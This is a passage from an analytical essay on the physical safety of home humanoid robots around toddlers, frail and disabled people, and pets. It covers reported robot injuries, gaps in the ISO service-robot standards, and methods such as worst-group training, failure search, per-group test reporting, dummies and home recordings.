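NEO is 1.68 metres tall, and a two-year-old is about 87 cm. If the robot fell on the child, its head would hit the child's at 4.9 metres per second, more than 1.5 times the highest speed in the crash tests. A real robot can bend its knees or take a step to soften the fall, and Sárosi found that how robots cope with falls is an active area of research. Padding would absorb some of the blow, but a 12 kg child would still be under a 30 kg robot.

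The separation distance is also too short to protect people if a humanoid falls. A falling humanoid can hit anyone within its own height, so NEO could hit someone 1.68 metres away. That is farther than the formula's distance for a walking adult and more than twice its distance for the woman with the walker. The formula assumes that a robot is harmless once it stops. This is true of an arm bolted to a factory floor, but a humanoid has to keep its motors running to stay upright.

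A robot can also injure someone while getting up. In early 2026, a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, made a man's nose bleed. A social media post said the robot had kicked him while trying to stand, and blamed training that rewarded it for doing whatever it took to get up. *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, instead says its limbs struck him as it fell. The post is weak evidence, but its explanation is plausible, because training that rewards getting up and doesn't penalize kicking a bystander would not teach a robot to avoid kicking people.

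### The kick in Xinjiang

In June 2026, a video circulated showing another G1 kicking a small boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-western China. 24.hu's *Brutálisan hasba rúgott egy kisgyereket egy robot Kínában* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the robot performing karate moves. The boy doubled over in pain. Shanghai Daily, which both 24.hu and Ta Nea cite, reported that he wasn't seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff reacted slowly.

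Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, adds that the boy was kindergarten age and had leaned in close while the robot did a spinning kick. A G1 had also hurt a child in March, when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province.

Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons but gives no source, and the figure looks low. Ta Nea reports that the robot's joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque. At a foot 60 cm from the hip, that torque produces a push of about 170 newtons, and the momentum of the swinging leg would add to it. Even Lim's figure is slightly above the 90 newtons that Behrens and colleagues propose as the limit for a blunt impact to an adult's stomach.

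The accident shows that a small child may walk right up to a moving humanoid, and that a robot weighing only about 32 kg can hurt him. It isn't evidence about simulated people. Lim says shows like this one use programmed moves, so a more varied set of avatars wouldn't have changed the choreography. A rope around the stage would probably have prevented the accident, as would a rule that stopped the robot when anyone came within reach of its foot.

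Ulanoff (2026) argued in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* that robots should stay away from people until they are 100 percent safe. No home robot could meet that condition, and neither could other common household hazards, such as dogs and staircases. A safety standard therefore has to set how much risk is acceptable, and for whom.

### The standard for robots outside factories

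ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually known as ISO 13482, covers robots that help people in daily life, "irrespective of age or capability". It deals mainly with harm to humans but, where appropriate, includes domestic animals, which it groups with property as "safety-related objects".

The 2014 edition contains few numbers. It states that no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed at the time. According to its introduction, future editions might give fuller figures for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women.

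In mid-2026, the second edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was a final draft awaiting formal approval, and the 2014 edition was still in force. ISO sent an earlier draft to national standards bodies for a vote in the autumn of 2024 and may have changed details since.

The 2024 draft adds requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that use lifts. It has separate sections on collisions, physical contact, and robots that become unstable while travelling or carrying loads, or after being hit. But its scope no longer mentions domestic animals and is "limited primarily to human safety".

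A footnote in the draft's list of referenced standards covers ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 metres per second figure. Makers who use figures from that standard must consider whether those figures suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. This requirement identifies the right problem, but the footnote gives no alternative speed, so a maker could consider the question and decide that 1.6 metres per second is good enough.

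In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) identified gaps in the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and called for a new standard for robots in public places. For homes, a 2025 report by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers recommended more specific rules on tripping, entanglement and unintended contact with vulnerable people. According to Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, the report recommends building these rules on ISO 13482 and enforcing them through national law and certification. It mainly covers care robots such as talking companions, many of which don't move around the house, but a rule about tripping matters even more for robots that do.

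### Whose walk sets the baseline

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticised the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety depends on the person as well as the robot, because a person changes what they do around the robot and the robot then responds to that change. For example, a robot that freezes in front of someone with a walker may pass every braking test and still make them back up and fall.

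Lee also argues that a standard can't be neutral about people. Any committee that picks a walking speed answers the question "Whose gait sets the baseline?", even if it doesn't say so. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee says the groups writing the standard don't systematically include them. Lee considers elderly residents, children, visitors and pets a normal part of a home, and argues that a robot that is safe only around healthy adults isn't really a domestic robot.

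The separation formula supports this argument, because both ways of setting a person's speed favour some people over others, even though the choice looks like a technical detail. A fixed speed of 1.6 metres per second gives the running child 54 cm too little room. Using each person's measured speed halves the room for the woman with the walker, although it looks more precise.

The 2024 draft has verification requirements for most of its hazards and includes an example of how to test braking distance, so IEEE Spectrum's introduction goes too far in saying that the revision doesn't propose testing methods. Lee makes the narrower and more convincing claim that the standard has no binding tests for hazards that arise from how people and robots affect each other. Lee also expects training data to reflect the diversity of domestic life, because companies pay workers around the world to record their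 chores. These recordings probably capture many kinds of kitchen, but they show only people fit enough to do the chores.

Enforcing rules is a job for governments, so a lack of enforcement is a weak objection to an ISO standard. The 2024 draft has two annexes that relate its requirements to European machinery law, which is legally binding.

There is also a good case for letting makers assess the risks of each robot, as ISO 13482 largely does. ISO points out that hazards vary with the type of robot, its purpose and how people use it. A 5 kg robot that carries pills shouldn't have to keep the same distance as a 60 kg humanoid that lifts laundry, and a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them. If all home robots had to stay 1.94 metres from everyone in case a child ran at them, they would be useless to a disabled person living alone in a small flat, who may need them most. Nobody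 has good pain data for toddlers, so an official limit for them would be a guess and could give false confidence.

This approach is weak because the manufacturer decides which people to consider. Under the 2024 draft, "allowed contact" means whatever contact the manufacturer permits. A manufacturer could carefully assess its robot for healthy adults, add a line to the manual about keeping children away, and sell the robot to families.

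The industrial standard offers a way to limit this problem without fixing one distance for every home. Hartmann and colleagues report that the handbook for a shared workspace must now state the force limits, contact areas, effective masses and stopping distances behind the safety claims. A similar rule for home robots would let makers do their own assessments but require them to publish the approach speeds and body weights they assumed. If a maker stated that its robot stops in time for someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, a parent whose four-year-old runs faster would know that the robot might not stop in time for the child.

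## Ways to represent the missing groups, and what each leaves out

Publishing a maker's assumptions warns families about a robot but doesn't make it safer. Improving safety requires more realistic simulated households, different training and testing, dummies, recordings from real homes, or limits on where the robot may work. Changing the training and testing is the cheapest option, but it depends on believable avatars of toddlers, frail people and pets. Getting those requires spending money, giving up some privacy, or both.

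### Sampling households instead of avatars

A simulator that picks each avatar independently at random will seldom put a toddler, a grandmother with a walker and a dog in one hallway, though a real family with those members could be there together every morning. If each kind makes up 5 percent of the simulated population and each scene has three avatars, all three kinds appear together in about one scene in 1,300.

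Developers can represent the missing groups by sampling a household first, then choosing the avatars, furniture and daily routine to fit its members. Census Bureau survey files are a good starting point because they list the age of everyone in a sampled home and whether each person has serious difficulty walking. They leave out pets and mobility aids, which developers would have to add from other surveys.

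Researchers at Amazon have built much of the software for this. *Realistic Synthetic Household Data Generation at Scale* (Singh, Idrees and Dauhajre, 2026) describes a program that generates homes and routines from written descriptions of a household's members. One part designs the rooms, another writes days or weeks of activities, and the program revises each to fit the other over several rounds. For example, it gives someone who works from home an office, and adds a basket to the house when laundry is planned. Changing a member's age, tidiness or sleep pattern shifted the generated homes and routines by 0.5 to 1.1 standard deviations.

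The program doesn't generate bodies or ways of moving. It can specify that a grandmother wakes at six and that her pills are on the kitchen counter, but the simulator will still show her as a healthy-looking adult from its avatar library. The routines also reflect a language model's portrayal of old age, a weakness they share with PopNavShift's personas.

ElMallah and colleagues used a good method to choose varied homes for HomeLoop. They started with 3,400 plans of real Swiss apartments and kept 2,100, using software that favoured plans that differed most from those already picked, so ordinary layouts didn't dominate the set. The residents of all 2,100 homes, however, come from the same ten characters. If a developer applied the same selection method to households, it would probably pick a three-generation household with a dog early on. Unusual households would then be over-represented,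 which is useful for training, but the robot's average score would no longer reflect its performance in a typical home.

### Training for the worst-served group

Even with realistic households, some groups remain rare, and a robot that handles them badly can still earn a good average score. Worst-group training removes this loophole. Let *L* be the average loss with one group, counting both collisions and delays. The training software looks for the policy with the smallest value of

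max(*L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃, …)

This formula doesn't include a group's share of encounters, so the result changes for the earlier robot, which could avoid most of its collisions with toddlers by slowing down near everyone. The robot still loses 100 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay.

| Average points lost | Adults | Toddlers | All encounters (5% with toddlers) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
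| Normal speed | 1 | 10 | 1.45 | 10 |
| Slowing down near everyone | 2 | 3 | 2.05 | 3 |

Ordinary training would choose the normal speed, and worst-group training would choose to slow down.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on photographs and text. In one task, a program had to tell whether celebrities had blond hair. Blond men made up less than 1 percent of the training photographs.

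| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Worst-group training did nothing by itself because the program had memorised the training photographs and got nearly all of them right in every group, so no group looked badly served. Stopping training early prevented this. Accuracy for the worst group more than doubled, while average accuracy fell by 3 points. A robot could memorise avatars in the same way. If its simulator has only one toddler, it may learn to avoid that toddler perfectly and still fail to avoid others.

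Unrealistic avatars cause more trouble in worst-group training than in ordinary training, because one badly simulated group can dominate. Suppose a badly animated cat darts under the robot's feet so fast that the robot hits it in 30 percent of encounters. Standing still for 20 seconds whenever anyone is near would cut this to 5 percent. With the delay counted, the cat's loss falls from 30 points to 25, so the worst-group score improves, even though the loss for adults rises from 2 points to about 20. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing each group's loss with the best that any policy has achieved for that group. An avatar that is too easy to avoid causes the opposite error. If the simulated toddler steps aside for the robot, toddlers never become the worst group and get no extra weight in training.

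Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured what happens when a robot prepares for people moving in implausible ways. A simulated robot planned routes among recorded pedestrians. A program called SocialGAN predicted where each person would go, and the robot planned either for those predictions or for worse cases. Coming within half a metre of someone counted as a collision.

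| Pedestrians the robot planned for | Collisions in 200 tasks | Near misses | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| Worse than predicted, moving in any way | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Worse than predicted, but moving plausibly | 11 | 55 | 195 |

Planning for implausible pedestrians kept the robot farther from people on average, yet it collided more often. Collisions fell from 22 to 11 when it planned for plausible pedestrians instead. That drop could be partly luck, but the drop in near misses is too large for luck to explain. The difficulty in homes is who decides which movements are plausible. SocialGAN learned from pedestrians in public places, so a planner that relies on it may treat a toddler stopping after three steps as implausible.

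### Searching for failures

Rare accidents take a long time to turn up by chance, so *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for them with a technique from software security, in which a program keeps altering the input to other software until something breaks. A tester could start with a robot carrying tea past a child, then vary the floor's friction, the amount of tea or the distance to the child. The program would keep the versions that came closest to harm and alter those again. It would score each version on how bad the harm was, whether the robot could still recover, and whether it did anything useful, because a robot could avoid harm by refusing every task.

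The score should include recovery because stopping can itself hurt someone. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. A gentler stop that kept the water much steadier took 0.87 seconds. For a child running at 2.5 metres per second, that difference adds 35 cm to the separation distance.

Tsai and colleagues report no experiments, but *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) showed that a similar search can work. The program varied the layout of a workspace and, in some tests, the simulated person's movements, looking for cases in which a robot arm took a long time to finish. A neural network predicted each outcome first, so the team simulated only the promising cases. In a joystick task, the search found failures that an older search method had missed,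 which occurred even when the user steered almost perfectly. The team then recreated four failures with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements.

Searching for the single worst case is less useful than collecting many different failures and fixing the likely ones. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) gives the example of a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, a case that is easy to find but unlikely to happen. In a home, the equivalent might be a dog that sprints at the robot from behind a door at 10 metres per second.

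Any such search covers only the kinds of people the tester thought to include. Tsai and colleagues list human proximity among the things to vary, but not age or mobility aids. A program that varies only an adult's speed and route will never reveal that the robot rolls over a crawling baby's hand.

Hospital records can supply some of the cases that testers overlook. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used injury reports to generate more than 360,000 written situations for Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The reports come from an American system that covers about 100 emergency departments and records roughly half a million injuries a year. Such records include many toddlers and older people because they are hurt so often.

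*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An AI model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity and decide whether telling the grandmother would help. The three strongest models of 2025 named the right injury 92 percent of the time on average, but the best score for judging an action's effect was 74 percent. Models also did worse with video than with text.

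Jindal and colleagues balanced the scenarios by type of injury but not by the age or disability of the person hurt. A developer could balance them by those too. The records leave out near misses and injured pets, and almost none of the accidents involve a home robot. The benchmark also tests a model's answers but not a robot's movements, so a robot that correctly identifies the poisoning risk could still knock the child over on its way to the grandmother.

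### Reporting results by group

Publishing results for each group costs almost nothing once the tests are done, and it shows where evidence is thin. This matters most when a robot has had no collisions at all. If its true collision rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

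*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Group | Encounters without a collision | Highest plausible rate | Collisions at that rate, with 20 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 3,000 | About 0.1% | One every 50 days |
| Wheelchair users | 30 | About 10% | Two a day |

Both records are perfect, but a robot could achieve the second and still be impossible for anyone in a wheelchair to live with. Even a high success rate can be inadequate when a robot acts often. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 percent of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day.

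The rule assumes that the encounters are independent. If all 30 involved the same few people, such as three wheelchair users, the test is weak evidence about anyone else. Even with 30 different people and no problems, the robot might consistently fail with up to a tenth of wheelchair users, such as those who push themselves backwards with their feet.

A simulator can easily supply 3,000 wheelchair encounters, but the resulting 0.1 percent figure applies only to simulated wheelchair users. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) sensibly treats simulation results as a condition for moving on to laboratory trials, not as proof of real-world reliability.

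Developers don't yet routinely report results this way. Hansen and Xu (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's new model for controlling robots beat its rivals on a test of detecting nearby humans. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and had it resume work when the area was clear. The announcement doesn't break the results down by age, posture or mobility aid, so a parent can't tell whether the model detects a crawling baby as well as a standing adult.

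### Dummies and test arenas

Physical tests avoid the simulator's errors, but they can leave out the same people. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the objects that industrial standards use to check whether a machine detects a person. These are cylinders and cones that represent a whole body, a leg or another body part. One standard covers them in a black material that reflects as little light as corduroy trousers, which is a useful test because dark cloth is hard for a laser scanner to detect. But Memmesheimer and colleagues note that these standards assume healthy working adults who have been told about the risks.

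In 2021, Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models of robotic lawnmower on dead hedgehogs. Every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young ones weighing less than 200 grams. Some models did no damage, while others cut the animals badly. Dead hedgehogs are hard to obtain and no two are alike, so the team developed dummies to replace them. They also watched live hedgehogs react to a mower with its blades disabled, which helped them decide how to position the dummies.

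The team published its proposed design for a standard test around the start of 2024, hoping that manufacturers and standards bodies would adopt it. At that point, no mower had to pass it. Some German cities, including Cologne, took the simpler step of banning robotic mowers at night, when hedgehogs are active.

Car testing is further along. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, pulls a child-sized dummy from behind parked vehicles into a car's path. A home version could send a toddler dummy out from behind a sofa, lay a cat dummy in a doorway, or roll an occupied wheelchair backwards. These tests would be repeatable and fairly cheap, but a dummy can't grab the robot's leg or react out of fear of falling.

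Tsai and colleagues want a "safe robot arena", a mock home where robots would face the dangerous cases found in simulation, with an annual competition. The arena's value would depend on who takes part. *RESONATE* (2026) is a physical test site for robots moving among people. In its first seven scenarios, volunteers walk at 0.4 to 1 metre per second and treat the robot as another person. The lower speed suits a frail adult, but the volunteers make room for the robot, as most avatars do.

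### Recording real homes

Recording in real homes would capture behaviour that the other methods struggle to imitate, such as toddlers stopping for no apparent reason and dogs sleeping in doorways. A few weeks of recording could show how often a robot encounters each of these. It would also show how residents change their behaviour as they get used to the robot, which no existing motion archive can show.

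One adult usually signs the consent form, but cameras in a home also record children, visitors and paid carers. In 2022, MIT Technology Review obtained images taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another a boy lying on a hallway floor with his face visible. Workers hired to label the images had shared them in online groups. iRobot said the people filmed had signed agreements, but several testers later told the magazine they felt misled.

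A toddler can't give consent, and the scarcity of children's data gives companies a reason to keep what they have. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had unlawfully kept children's voice recordings from Alexa. The Federal Trade Commission said the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Children also move differently, so robot makers will have the same reason to keep recordings of their movements.

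Being filmed carries further risks for disabled people. An unusual walk can identify someone even when software blurs their face. Many wheelchair users can stand or take a few steps, and an insurer that obtained a video of this might use it to dispute a claim. Deleting the video and keeping only the movement data reduces these risks, but it also removes the record of the wheelchair, the furniture and any pets.

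The homes would not be typical either. NEO launched at $20,000, or $499 a month, which excludes many older and disabled people on low incomes. Early buyers also need to be comfortable with cameras. A company could correct some of this bias by lending robots to other households and paying those households to take part, provided they could withdraw and have their recordings deleted.

More data about a group doesn't guarantee that it will be portrayed fairly. In 2024, Kelly Avery Mack, Cynthia Bennett and colleagues, some of them disabled, asked 25 disabled people to discuss AI-generated images of disability. The participants kept seeing the same few stereotypes, and the paper's title quotes a complaint, "They only care to show us the wheelchair". In an earlier paper, Bennett and Os Keyes argued that making AI "fairer" to disabled people can leave the people who control it just as powerful.

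Training a robot on caricatures is also a safety problem. If every simulated wheelchair user has motionless legs and never leaves the chair, the robot may move into the space where a real user is about to stand up. Adding a second wheelchair avatar with a different face but the same movements wouldn't fix this.

Disabled people can point out such errors before anyone collects more data, and say what they want from a robot. A woman with a walker might prefer it to wait in another room, even if it could pass her safely. Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and can't speak, has worked with robotics researchers for more than a decade and has controlled robots in his own home. One person's preferences can't represent everyone's, though, and toddlers and dogs need someone else to speak for them. Developers should pay a varied group to help design the tests, instead of asking a few people to approve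 a finished robot.

### Limiting what the robot may do

Until better evidence exists, makers can restrict the robot, most mildly by making it slow down near anything that moves and that it can't identify with high confidence. Slowing from 0.6 to 0.2 metres per second reduces the separation distance for a running child from 1.94 to 1.09 metres. It also lengthens a 10-metre trip from 17 to 50 seconds, which hardly matters for a task like laundry. The rule fails when the robot misidentifies something with high confidence, or when a dog hasn't moved yet.

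*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, in which the robot takes account of how uncertain its predictions about pedestrians are. The robot reached its goal safely in about 97 percent of tests under familiar conditions, and it coped better than earlier methods when pedestrians changed their speed or behaviour. Such a robot can notice that a toddler is hard to predict without knowing that she is a toddler, but usually only after she has done something unexpected.

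Human supervision helps less than it seems to. If a remote operator takes one second to see a running child and press stop, the child has run 2.5 metres in that time. Supervisors are more useful for keeping the robot out of rooms where there is a child. But they also watch the household, which brings back the privacy problem.

A ban on use around small children is the easiest rule to write and, if families follow it, the one that protects children best. It makes sense for a heavy humanoid that might fall. But it shifts the work of keeping children safe from the maker to parents, who would have to send the robot away whenever a child wakes from a nap. A rule that the robot must halt whenever anyone is near is practical only in homes that are empty for much of the day.

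These limits are a minor inconvenience for healthy adults but a bigger problem for people who are always at home, can't supervise the robot or can't pay someone else to do so. Exclusion can also perpetuate itself, because if only healthy adults may use the robot, only their homes supply new recordings, and the next version will suit them even better. Makers could break this cycle by paying for supervised trials in the excluded homes, instead of waiting for those households to become profitable customers. Otherwise, a father who uses a wheelchair and has a two-year-old might not be allowed a robot, even though he could use one to pick toys up off the floor.
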